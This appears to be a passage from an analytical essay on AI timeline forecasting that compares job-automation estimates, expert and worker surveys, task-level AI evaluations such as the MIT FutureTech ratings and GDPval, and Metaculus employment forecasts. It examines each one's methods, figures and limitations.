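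A later OECD study, *Automation, skills use and training*, used finer occupation groups and tasks closer to Frey and Osborne's obstacles. It found a higher share of automatable jobs, as one would expect if coarse data had lowered the earlier figure. According to a press report reposted by Center for Jobs, the study gave 14% of jobs in 32 countries a probability of automation above 0.7, and another 32% a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would raise the share from 14% to 46%, so the same study could be quoted as either reassuring or alarming.

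None of these estimates has its own date for automation. Arntz and colleagues took their assumptions about what machines can do from the 70 labels, so their 9% is neither independent evidence about AI nor a forecast for 2036. The difference between counting tasks and counting occupations also appears in the AI Impacts surveys, as the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but that gap comes from respondents' answers rather than from how the estimates are calculated.

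### The same seventy jobs and a larger jury

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, checked the labels by asking more people. In early 2017 he asked 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and readers of an article on the news site The Conversation which of the 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation in the next two decades. The original labels had no time frame. At the end of the survey, respondents estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's sense of a machine that can do most human professions.

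| | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents in the job results | 200 | 101 | 473 |
| Occupations at risk, of 70 (mean) | 31.1 | 29.0 | 36.5 |
| Occupations at risk, of 70 (median) | 33 | 29 | 37 |
| 10% chance of HLMI (median) | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (median) | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% chance of HLMI (median) | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

(The last dated option was 2100, so the two latest figures must depend on what Walsh assumed about people who answered "after 2100".)

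The experts were more cautious than Frey and Osborne's group, but they still expected over 40% of the occupations to be at risk by 2037. The readers' median of 37 matches the original 37 exactly, though this is less impressive because the article had just introduced them to Frey and Osborne's report. The layout may have influenced all three groups. Each page listed five of the remaining occupations that Frey and Osborne's classifier ranked riskiest and five that it ranked safest. Anyone who noticed the mixture, or felt that about half of each list should be at risk, would end up near 35.

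Across the sample, people who expected HLMI later also tended to label fewer occupations as at risk. Walsh takes this as a sign that the experts' answers were consistent, which is reassuring. But a forecaster shouldn't average the two answers as if they were separate evidence, because that would count the same pessimism twice. An expert who thinks AI progress is slow will give both a late date and a short list of jobs for that reason.

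The jump from 31 occupations by 2037 to most professions by 2061 also shows roughly how long the experts thought it would take to get from the easier jobs on the list to the rest. Frey and Osborne's "rough timeline" couldn't have shown this, because nobody had asked the people who labelled the jobs when any of them would be automated.

### Rating tasks directly

Osborne later joined an attempt to replace the labels with something finer. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, showed each expert five occupations and the five most important O\*NET tasks in each. The experts rated the tasks on a scale:

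1. Not automatable today
2. Mostly not automatable today, with a human doing most of it
3. Mostly automatable today, with a human still needed
4. Completely automatable today

The experts could also answer "unsure". The survey collected 4,599 ratings. A statistical method then combined the ratings of each task, accounting for how each expert tended to agree or disagree with the others. For example, if one expert calls almost everything completely automatable, the method can give that expert's "completely automatable" ratings less weight.

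This removes two of the problems with the 70 labels. Nobody has to decide whether a whole occupation is a 1 or a 0, and the word "today" makes the date clear. A single survey gives only a starting point, but repeating it every few years would show how fast the ratings rise, and a forecaster could extrapolate from that. The statistical method can't detect an error that most of the experts share, because it compares each expert with the others. The experts also rate each task from a one-line description. In a direct test, a machine would attempt the task and someone who does the job would mark the result.

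Gruetzemacher and colleagues did ask for dates, as well as for the share of tasks that could be automated in 2018. They gave every *unique* paid task equal weight, so restocking shelves counts as much as restoring harpsichords, although it employs vastly more people. Their respondents' estimate that 60% of tasks would be automatable within ten years could therefore mean much more or much less than 60% of working hours.

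The same respondents weren't entirely consistent. Their median estimates were 40% of tasks in five years and 60% in ten, and a straight line between these reaches 50% after seven and a half years. But when they were asked directly how long it would take to have an even chance of automating 50% of tasks, their median answer was ten years. Fixing a different part of the question changed the answer, as it did with AI Impacts, but here by only a couple of years.

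They also separated a collection of specialized systems from a single "broadly capable" one. These are the median numbers of years from 2018:

| Share of tasks, and kind of AI | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, many systems together | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90%, many systems together | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90%, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99%, many systems together | 25 | 50 | 99 |
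| 99%, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Requiring one system to do everything adds seven and a half years to the median at 90% of tasks, but nothing at 99%. Respondents may have thought that the last few tasks would need general intelligence anyway, or they may have chosen 50 years because it is a round number. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave significantly earlier dates than attendees of the two mainstream conferences, as Müller and Bostrom's survey would suggest. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one answer beyond 5,000 years. The researchers took these answers to mean "never" and left them out of the averages, which makes the medians slightly earlier than they would otherwise be.

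Their forecast for 2023 has come due, but nobody can score it without an agreed count of tasks.

### Exposure to language models

After ChatGPT's release, researchers began rating whether AI could speed up tasks, a lower bar than automating them. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, rated the tasks in O\*NET for "exposure" to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A task counts as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. The raters sorted tasks into three main groups: those not exposed, those exposed to an ordinary chatbot, and those exposed only if someone built additional software around the model, for example to search a company's files.

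The researchers scored each occupation by adding up its exposed tasks. Their middle measure counts each task that needs extra software as half a task. They estimated that around 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and that 19% had at least half.

Human annotators who were used to judging the output of language models did one set of ratings, and GPT-4 did another, following nearly the same instructions. The two sets were similar overall but often disagreed about individual tasks. Using a model is cheap, so researchers can repeat the exercise whenever systems improve. But GPT-4 may have little information about its own abilities, and its ratings shifted when the researchers changed the wording of the instructions. The human raters knew language models well, but most had no experience of the jobs they were rating.

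Exposure differs from automation because a person may still do half the work. If a job consists of ten equally long tasks and eight of them now take half as long, the whole job takes 60% of the time it did. Whether anyone then loses their job depends on how many orders come in, as with the translation agency. The study did not assess whether the technology would help workers or replace them.

The difference is clearest for mathematicians. Frey and Osborne used them as an example of a job protected by creativity, while Eloundou's human raters gave the job 100% exposure when the ratings allowed for extra software. The two results are compatible, because a mathematician still directs every step of a proof when a program halves the time each step takes.

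Exposure is also a poor measure of progress, which is a serious drawback for estimating timelines. A task gets the same score whether AI halves the time it takes or does it without human help. Once a task is fully exposed, its score can't rise any further, so it can't show when AI goes from assisting with the task to replacing the worker, which is what AGI forecasters want to predict. The category for additional software makes this worse, because tasks can count as exposed in 2023 on the basis of software that might not be built until years later.

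### What happened to the high scorers

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with the change in employment in 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. The high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% and the others by 10.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. One high-risk occupation, personal care aides, nearly doubled. The full range of scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. Occupations with higher scores tended to grow less, but the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation between occupations. This relationship mostly disappeared when Coelli and Borland accounted for economists' older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1%, and the other broad groups by 11 or 12%.

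This is good evidence against using the scores to forecast employment over five years, but it is a weak test of what machines can do. Frey and Osborne expressly left out adoption and the demand for labor, and employment of care aides could double whether or not anyone could build a robot carer. The test also covers only five years, not the decade or two they had in mind, and it ends before the first widely used chatbots were released.

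Sampson (2024), in *Predicting Job Automation*, measured automation with O\*NET survey ratings instead of employment data. Workers rated how automated their job is from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). Across 397 jobs with recent ratings, Frey and Osborne's scores explained about 10% of the variation in the 2023 database's ratings, while the same jobs' ratings in the 2011 database explained 46%. The scores explained none of the variation in how much ratings changed between the two databases, which is what a forecast is supposed to predict.

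However, the ratings are a poor test of any forecast, because they can fall when machines take over work. The average rating fell slightly during a period when few people would say that automation declined. Sampson suggests that workers' standards may have risen, so that someone who once thought of a word processor as automation now thinks of it as a typewriter. The survey also includes only people who still have a job, so if software replaces the most automated half of a profession, the remaining half will truthfully report less automation.

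*Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) found little sign that such scores add much. It used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two vulnerability scores based on expert opinion explained about 15% of the variation in automation, while the 25 most useful O\*NET job features explained about 55%. Picking the best 25 features out of 251 will have inflated the second figure, but the gap is large. The features associated with automation also stayed the same over the 20 years, while the jobs themselves became more suitable for it.

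Jobs change after experts label them, which makes the labels harder to check against what happens later. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) found that most of the change in what American workers did between 2005 and 2015 came from changes within occupations rather than from workers moving between them. How automated or repetitive an occupation was at the start was only weakly related to its later employment. By the time a forecast based on a 2010 task list comes due, some of the listed tasks will have disappeared and workers in that job will be doing others.

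Exposure scores have done better at predicting what work people use AI for. In *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to O\*NET work activities, then scored occupations by how much people successfully used Copilot for those activities. These scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with Eloundou's scores for direct exposure, so the 2023 raters evidently had a good idea of which kinds of work people would use a chatbot for. Part of the agreement may come from the method, since Microsoft also used a language model to match conversations to activities. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the work AI could do alone.

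### Turning a rating into a question

Forecasters can be scored on ratings of this kind only if someone publishes the ratings later. Metaculus tried forecasting such a rating in January 2021 with *How much will the average degree of automation change* (2021), which asked about the change in key American professions from December 2020 to several later dates. The title resembles the name of the O\*NET item that Sampson used, so the question presumably relies on that item. The last part is due to resolve at the end of 2029.

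On one version of the question, 76 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 1.70, with quartiles of −1.04 and 4.74. The result was 1.31, within that range. The forecasters put more than a quarter of the probability on a fall in automation, which was sensible given past changes in the O\*NET ratings.

The question resolved on time, and the forecasts were close to the result. But if the number comes from workers' own ratings, a forecaster could get it right without any opinion about AI, by knowing how slowly O\*NET updates its surveys and how quickly people get used to new software. If software replaced half of a profession before 2029, the survey would cover only the workers who remained.

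A newer question, Metaculus' *Share of 2025 human tasks automated in 2029* (2025), asks what percentage of the tasks that American workers did in 2025 will be "primarily automated" four years later. A good answer would be much more useful for estimating a timeline, but it would require an agreed count of the tasks and a decision on what "primarily" means. An early copy of the page shows one forecaster.

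## Worker ratings of AI on real job tasks

Researchers can now have a language model attempt a task and ask someone who does that job to rate the result, rather than asking experts to rate the task from its description. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT research group FutureTech, is probably the broadest study of this kind. It collected more than 60,000 ratings on over 6,000 O\*NET tasks. Among tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models produced acceptable work on roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Unlike Frey and Osborne's labels, these ratings show a trend that forecasters can extend.

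### What the raters marked

The researchers started from the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and had GPT-4 pick out those where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words, which had to contain all the information needed and ask for a written answer. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario in up to 700 words. The results published in July 2026 cover 6,648 tasks, most of them with two scenarios.

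The raters were Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through an online survey platform. Each one first confirmed that the scenario was realistic and typical of the task, then graded the five answers without being told that AI had written them. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks or contradictory responses.

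Raters used a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see the answer:

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers at this level or better |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | 100% |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing | – |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's, without edits | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's, without edits | 27% |

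In the main results, a rating of 7 or more counts as success. An answer that saves the worker half an hour but still needs correcting is therefore a failure, although the same task could count as exposed under an exposure score.

Success rates by job family range from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The scenarios covered only what a model could do in writing, which might include a fault report but not the repair, so the high figure for repairs doesn't mean that AI is close to replacing mechanics.

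### From 70% to a date

A success rate can't pass 100%, so its gains must eventually shrink. Mertens and colleagues therefore work in log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they can grow without limit. On this scale, steady progress means the odds multiply by the same factor in each period.

At 60% the odds are 1.5, and at 70% they are 2.33, so they grew by a factor of 1.56 in five quarters. There are 17 quarters between the third quarter of 2025 and the last of 2029. If the pace holds, the odds at the end of 2029 are

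2.33 × 1.56^(17/5) ≈ 10.5

which is a success rate of 10.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 91%. The researchers fitted their trend to all the marks for the best models of each period, rather than to two rounded figures, and projected 88% to 97% by 2030, with the higher rates for shorter tasks. They regard this as an upper bound, because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may be hard to sustain.

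The sample of tasks also makes a noticeable difference. Preliminary results that Mertens and colleagues published in March 2026, based on about 17,000 ratings, put the best models of early 2024 at about 50% on tasks of three to four hours. The July figures imply about 58% for tasks of that length. At the pace of progress in the July version, the difference equals nearly a year.

### Waves, tides and a misleading doubling time

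The study's title refers to how success varies with task length. METR, a research organization that tests AI mostly on software and research tasks, found that success falls steeply as tasks get longer. In its data, a tenfold increase in length would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%. In the MIT raters' data, the same increase would lower it only to 53%. With METR's steep curve, progress comes as a "crashing wave", in which models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding within a short time. With the flatter MIT curve, it comes as a "rising tide", in which models improve at tasks of every length together.

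The difference may arise because most of METR's tasks have a correct answer, while the MIT scenarios are open-ended. The researchers consider it implausible that errors in the raters' estimates of task length are hiding a steep curve, because they calculated that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5. But the design of the scenarios could also be flattening the curve. The average task was estimated to take a person more than ten hours, yet the model received everything it needed in about 150 words and replied in 700 or fewer. A person would presumably spend some of those hours finding information that the model is given in the scenario, so a longer task needn't be much harder for the model.

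The flat curve also shortens the doubling time for task length, because a small rise in success corresponds to a large increase in length. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. If the curve were about four times steeper, like METR's, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by success rates. Their claim that progress is even faster at the higher quality standards is true of the doubling time (1.6 months for superior work) but not of failures, which take 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve at that standard, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the minimal one.

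### A different curve, a higher standard, more tasks

The choice of curve has little effect on the forecast for 2029 but a large effect on the forecast for near-perfect work. This table starts from the same 60% and 70% and extends them in three ways: adding two percentage points every quarter, multiplying the odds as above, or cutting the failure rate by 25% every five quarters (as from 40% to 30%).

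| Success rate | Straight line | Log-odds | Failures shrink by a constant fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 90% | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 95% | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 99% | 2029 | 2036 | 2040 |

The straight line soon passes 100%, so it can't be right for long. The other two curves are both reasonable and fit the two starting figures equally well, but they reach 99% four years apart. When the researchers tried an alternative that behaves much like the last column at high success rates, their projections for 2030 barely changed. This makes the 2030 projections more credible, but not those for later years.

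Success could also level off below 100% because of the raters. All five answers each rater saw came from models, so the study doesn't measure how often the same people would accept a colleague's work. If they would reject 15% of answers regardless of quality, success could never pass 85%, and the same two starting figures would lead to 83% at the end of 2029. A forecaster might then conclude that AI had stalled, even though raters accepted its work as often as they would a person's.

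At the pace calculated above, requiring average rather than minimal quality delays the date by less than a year, and requiring superior quality delays it by only two to three years. The study projects success rates by 2030 of 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for superior work.

Leaving out more than a third of O\*NET's tasks has a larger effect. If models in 2029 succeed at 91% of the tasks that passed the GPT-4 screening and at none of the others, they would do 57% of all O\*NET tasks. Succeeding at every task that passed would raise this to only 63%. Zero is probably too low for the excluded tasks, since the GPT-4 screening is out of date about what language models can help with. Still, a forecaster who wants a date for *every* task, as in the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, needs a separate forecast for physical work. These percentages also give every task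 equal weight, however many hours people spend on it.

### Ten steps at 90%

A 91% success rate on tasks could mean that models always succeed at 91% of tasks, or that they succeed at every task 91% of the time. An employer could hand over most of the work in the first case, but would have to check everything in the second. In either case, the rate doesn't mean that AI can do 91% of jobs.

Suppose a project has ten steps, AI gets each one right 90% of the time, and the project fails if any step fails. If the failures are independent, the project has a 35% chance of success (0.9¹⁰). To complete nine projects out of ten, AI would have to get each step right 99% of the time. Raising the requirement from 90% to 99% per step moves the date in the log-odds column above from 2029 to 2036.

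The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently, and all are required | 35% |
| The same, but the project survives one failed step | 74% |
| The same as the first row, but AI notices each failure and gets one more try | 90% |
| Each step succeeds 90% of the time, but all the failures fall in the same projects | 90% |
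| The first step succeeds 90% of the time, and each later one is two points less reliable | 12% |

Assuming that AI's failures at different steps are independent is too pessimistic when some projects are harder than others. If a client's files are disorganized, AI may fail at several steps of that project and at none in the next. The assumption is also too pessimistic when someone can catch mistakes before they do harm, as in most offices.

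The calculation is too optimistic when a step depends on the quality of the one before. The MIT scenarios give the model clean and complete information, but in a real project it would have to work from its own earlier output. A minimally sufficient summary may leave out details that the next step needs. A list of tasks can also omit the work that connects them, such as noticing that the client has changed their mind and a step needs to be redone.

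The flat curve in the MIT data is evidence against treating a long task as a chain of short tasks that fail independently. If models succeed at 60% of one-hour tasks, they would complete a chain of ten only 0.6% of the time, but the raters' marks imply that they succeed at more than 50% of ten-hour tasks. However, the model wrote one answer to one prompt even for a ten-hour task, so the marks don't show how well it would carry a project through ten separate stages.

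Usage data from Anthropic's Claude models gives some idea of how much users' corrections help. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic estimated that requests sent by other software succeeded about 60% of the time for tasks under an hour and 45% for tasks over five hours. The success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. In chat, where users do part of the work by redirecting the model along the way, it would not fall to 50% until tasks reached about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to those corrections, though people may also bring different tasks to a chat.

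### Whole deliverables and projects

Other tests avoid the arithmetic by judging a finished product. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval. It covers only 44 occupations, but it provides the human baseline that the MIT study lacks, because experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which is better or call it a tie.

The scores that OpenAI published in 2026 with its model GPT-5.5 are the share of comparisons that the AI won or tied:

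| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Experts preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in about 15% of comparisons. The model's score of about 85% counts ties as well as wins, so if experts had found every pair equally good, it would have scored 100%. The score also doesn't distinguish losing entries that were slightly worse from ones that were disastrous, which matters a great deal to an employer deciding whether to check the model's work.

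The MIT trend measures the share of answers that pass a fixed standard, while the other percentage is the share of contests that a model wins or ties. The MIT trend doesn't reach 85% until early 2028, so a forecaster who mixed the two measures could wrongly conclude that AI was two years ahead of schedule.

GDPval results are also becoming harder to track over time. The score tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, leave out GDPval but include newer tests. One is Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI describes as an evaluation of long-running professional workflows, and on which GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, still runs its own version of GDPval, but its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, against 1600 for the model that anchors the scale.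 Under the usual Elo formula, it should beat that model about 82% of the time, but the rating doesn't show how it would do against a person.

New models don't always do better at this work. On the previous version of the same test, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It took about half as many turns per task (24 instead of 45), so its lower score may reflect less work on each task rather than less capability.

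Results can depend even more on who runs the test. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' implementation gives them 69% and 60%. A forecaster who took Sol's score from OpenAI and Astra's from Artificial Analysis would find a gap of about 51 points, compared with 23 points in OpenAI's results and 9 in Artificial Analysis'.

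Scores are much lower when everything must be right, as the ten-step example would suggest. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is closer to a test of whole jobs. It uses complete freelance projects, many of which involve design, video or 3D models rather than text, and measures whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When it came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that figure doesn't show what AI can do now. But the best models released only months before the index produced written answers to 1.5-hour tasks that the MIT raters accepted more than 70% of the time. Estimates of the share of work that AI could do at that time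 therefore depend heavily on whether one counts projects or written answers.

### What people expect of their own jobs

Workers can also estimate how much of their own job AI will be able to do. Anthropic asked its staff and the American public for this estimate in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the staff think AI will be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. The average estimate was 75% among staff and 28% among US workers, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, which gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults.

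Only a small part of the gap between Anthropic's staff and Americans overall arises because the staff do work that suits AI, while many Americans repair roofs or look after patients. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the study, gives an average of 33% for Americans in computing, engineering and science, and 40% for those among them who regularly use AI. Having a technical job and using AI regularly therefore accounts for 12 of the 47 points between the two groups.

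The groups don't disagree much about current AI either. About a quarter of each thinks AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. They disagree about how fast it will improve. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out that Anthropic's staff often use models before release and have larger budgets for AI tools, which may give them good reasons to expect faster progress. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and the company's value depends on other people expecting it too. The survey can't separate these influences.

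The staff's figure is high even compared with the work of Anthropic's own economists. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, presents three scenarios, and in the most extreme one AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The two figures aren't strictly inconsistent, because AI could do most of the work at an AI company well before it does half of the work in the whole economy.

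Workers' self-reports are better evidence about their tasks than about when AI will be able to do them. A worker knows which parts of her job are missing from O\*NET, and whether a usable draft saves her time. But to estimate what AI will do in 2030, she also has to forecast AI progress, and most workers have no special knowledge of that. Even estimates of what AI can do now vary with the worker's experience. In an earlier Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years' experience thought AI could do about ten percentage points less of their work than people in their first year did, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of*. The experienced workers may know of difficulties that beginners haven't met, have harder jobs, or be reluctant to believe that AI can do what they spent years learning.

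Businesses have some track record of predicting their own AI use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares what American firms told the Census Bureau about their future AI use with what they later reported. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations. But these firms were reporting plans for their own behavior, which they partly control. The people answering Anthropic's survey, except perhaps some of the staff, don't control what AI will be able to do in 2030.

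Another question in the survey offers an earlier check on the staff's estimates for 2030. Nine out of ten staff expect AI to be able to carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of US adults. If it can't by then, the staff's 2030 estimates should become less credible.

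## Employment forecasts as evidence about capability

Official statistics record how many people work in each occupation, so a forecast of employment can resolve without anyone judging what AI can do. Such forecasts also concern automation, so they seem to combine the advantages of resolvable questions and job surveys. But a timeline forecaster wants to know when AI will be *able* to do the work, and employment also depends on many other things.

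### Forecasting the number of jobs

Since April 2026, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has published forecasts of how American employment will change from its 2025 level. The forecasts cover total employment in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and employment in 15 occupations in 2030 and 2035, five of which also have forecasts for 2027. The hub also has questions on wages, working hours, graduate unemployment and productivity.

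The occupation questions resolve using an annual count by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which covers 830 occupations. If the bureau changes its categories, Metaculus will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories. Anyone can take part, but on 18 October 2026 the questions about total and occupational employment had only 30 to 56 forecasters each, compared with about 1,700 on the weak AGI question in June. Five of the Hub's forecasters are professionals with strong records, and they have to explain their reasoning.

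The first column of figures comes from Metaculus' launch post and the second from Metaculus' October statistics:

| Median forecast for 2035, compared with 2025 | At launch | 18 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | about −3% | −3.3% |
| Average of the three lowest occupations | −17.2% | −11.4% |
| Average of the three highest occupations | +4.6% | +7.1% |

The BLS itself projects growth of about 3% over the decade.

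The launch post calls the two groups of occupations the most and least "AI-exposed", which is misleading. Metaculus used published exposure scores, which rate how much of a job's work AI could help with, to choose a varied set of occupations, but it formed the groups by taking the three lowest and three highest forecasts. Any 15 differing forecasts would produce a gap this way, so the gap doesn't show that exposed jobs will do worse. The groups also aren't stable. At launch, forecasters expected employment to grow for restaurant servers and schoolteachers, but by October they expected it to fall by 6% and 5% respectively.

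Between March and October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' strong AGI question moved nearly two years earlier. Over roughly the same months, the forecast for total employment in 2035 hardly changed, and the forecast for the worst-hit occupations became milder. The two sets of forecasters may barely overlap, so this doesn't prove anyone was inconsistent. But someone tracking AI timelines through the employment forecasts would have missed the change in the AGI forecast.

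It is also hard to tell how much of the expected job loss is due to AI. Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a rough baseline for a world with little or no AI, and the October forecast is 6.3 points below it. But forecasters on the Hub also predicted what would happen if AI stopped improving on benchmarks, and their median for 2035 is then −0.8%. Further AI progress therefore accounts for only about 2.5 of the 6.3 points. The rest must come from the spread of AI that already exists, or from forecasters being more pessimistic than the BLS about other things.

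Even the 2.5 points are uncertain, because different people answered the two questions. A similar question assumes that the economy grows, which should raise the employment forecast, but the forecast for 2030 is lower with the assumption (−1.4%) than without it (−0.7%). Metaculus plans to publish a comparison that probably uses only the professionals, so that the same people answer each version.

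### Assuming the capability first

A larger survey makes much more use of such assumptions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average, which may be why only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed it. (Some of those turned out not to meet the criteria.)

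Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

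An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The instructions told respondents to consider capability rather than adoption. These are the average probabilities:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The AI experts' forecasts were close to the economists'. The experts gave the slow scenario a 38% chance, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), and the other two a combined 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey.

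Respondents then forecast economic statistics under each scenario. One was the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. The medians were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| AI experts, 2030 | 62.0% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 62.1% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
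| Economists, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |

Even when economists assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks, they expect labor force participation in 2030 to be only 2.2 points lower than with slow progress. Participation fell by more than that, from 63.3% to 60.1%, in two months at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The forecasts may be too cautious. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it, which would be another case of anchoring bias.

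Asking for forecasts under each scenario separates two disagreements that a single forecast hides. Take two invented forecasters who both expect a participation rate of 61.2% in 2030:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Participation if progress is rapid | Participation otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 62% | 61.2% |
| Second | 10% | 54% | 62% | 61.2% |

The first forecaster thinks very capable AI is four times as likely as the second does, but expects it to affect employment much less. The last column alone doesn't show this disagreement because the two differences offset each other.

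Karger and colleagues used the real answers to break down the variance in economists' forecasts of participation in 2050. Disagreement about what would happen within a scenario makes up 40% of the total, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios are makes up 0.2%. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

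The 0.2% probably understates disagreement about capability. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress count as agreeing about AI. People who assume rapid progress may also have different AI capabilities in mind. Karger and colleagues think this second problem is small, because most written explanations that departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

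A separate comparison supports their conclusion. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts.

But if progress turns out to be slow, nobody can score the conditional forecasts that assumed rapid progress. The scenario question also asks which description a panel of experts would choose, so it shares some of the problems of LEAP's scenario question.

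### From jobs back to capability

A timeline forecaster can infer from a fall in employment that AI able to do the jobs has arrived only if such a fall is much more likely when that AI exists than when it doesn't.

The economists' own forecasts imply that it isn't. The median economist's 80% range for participation in 2030 is between seven and eight points wide, both overall and under rapid progress. Suppose her forecasts are bell curves of that width, centered on 59.3% for rapid progress and 61.3% for the other two scenarios together. She starts with a 14% chance of rapid progress. If participation in 2030 is exactly the 59.3% she expects in the rapid scenario, that figure is only 1.25 times as likely with rapid progress as without it, so her probability should rise from 14% to 17%. Participation would have to fall to about 52% before she thought rapid progress as likely as not. (Bell curves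 are least reliable for values that extreme, so the 52% is only a rough guide.)

The link is so weak partly because employers take time to adopt a technology. Patrick Molgaard, one of Metaculus' professional forecasters, points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although their work was already more or less obsolete. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

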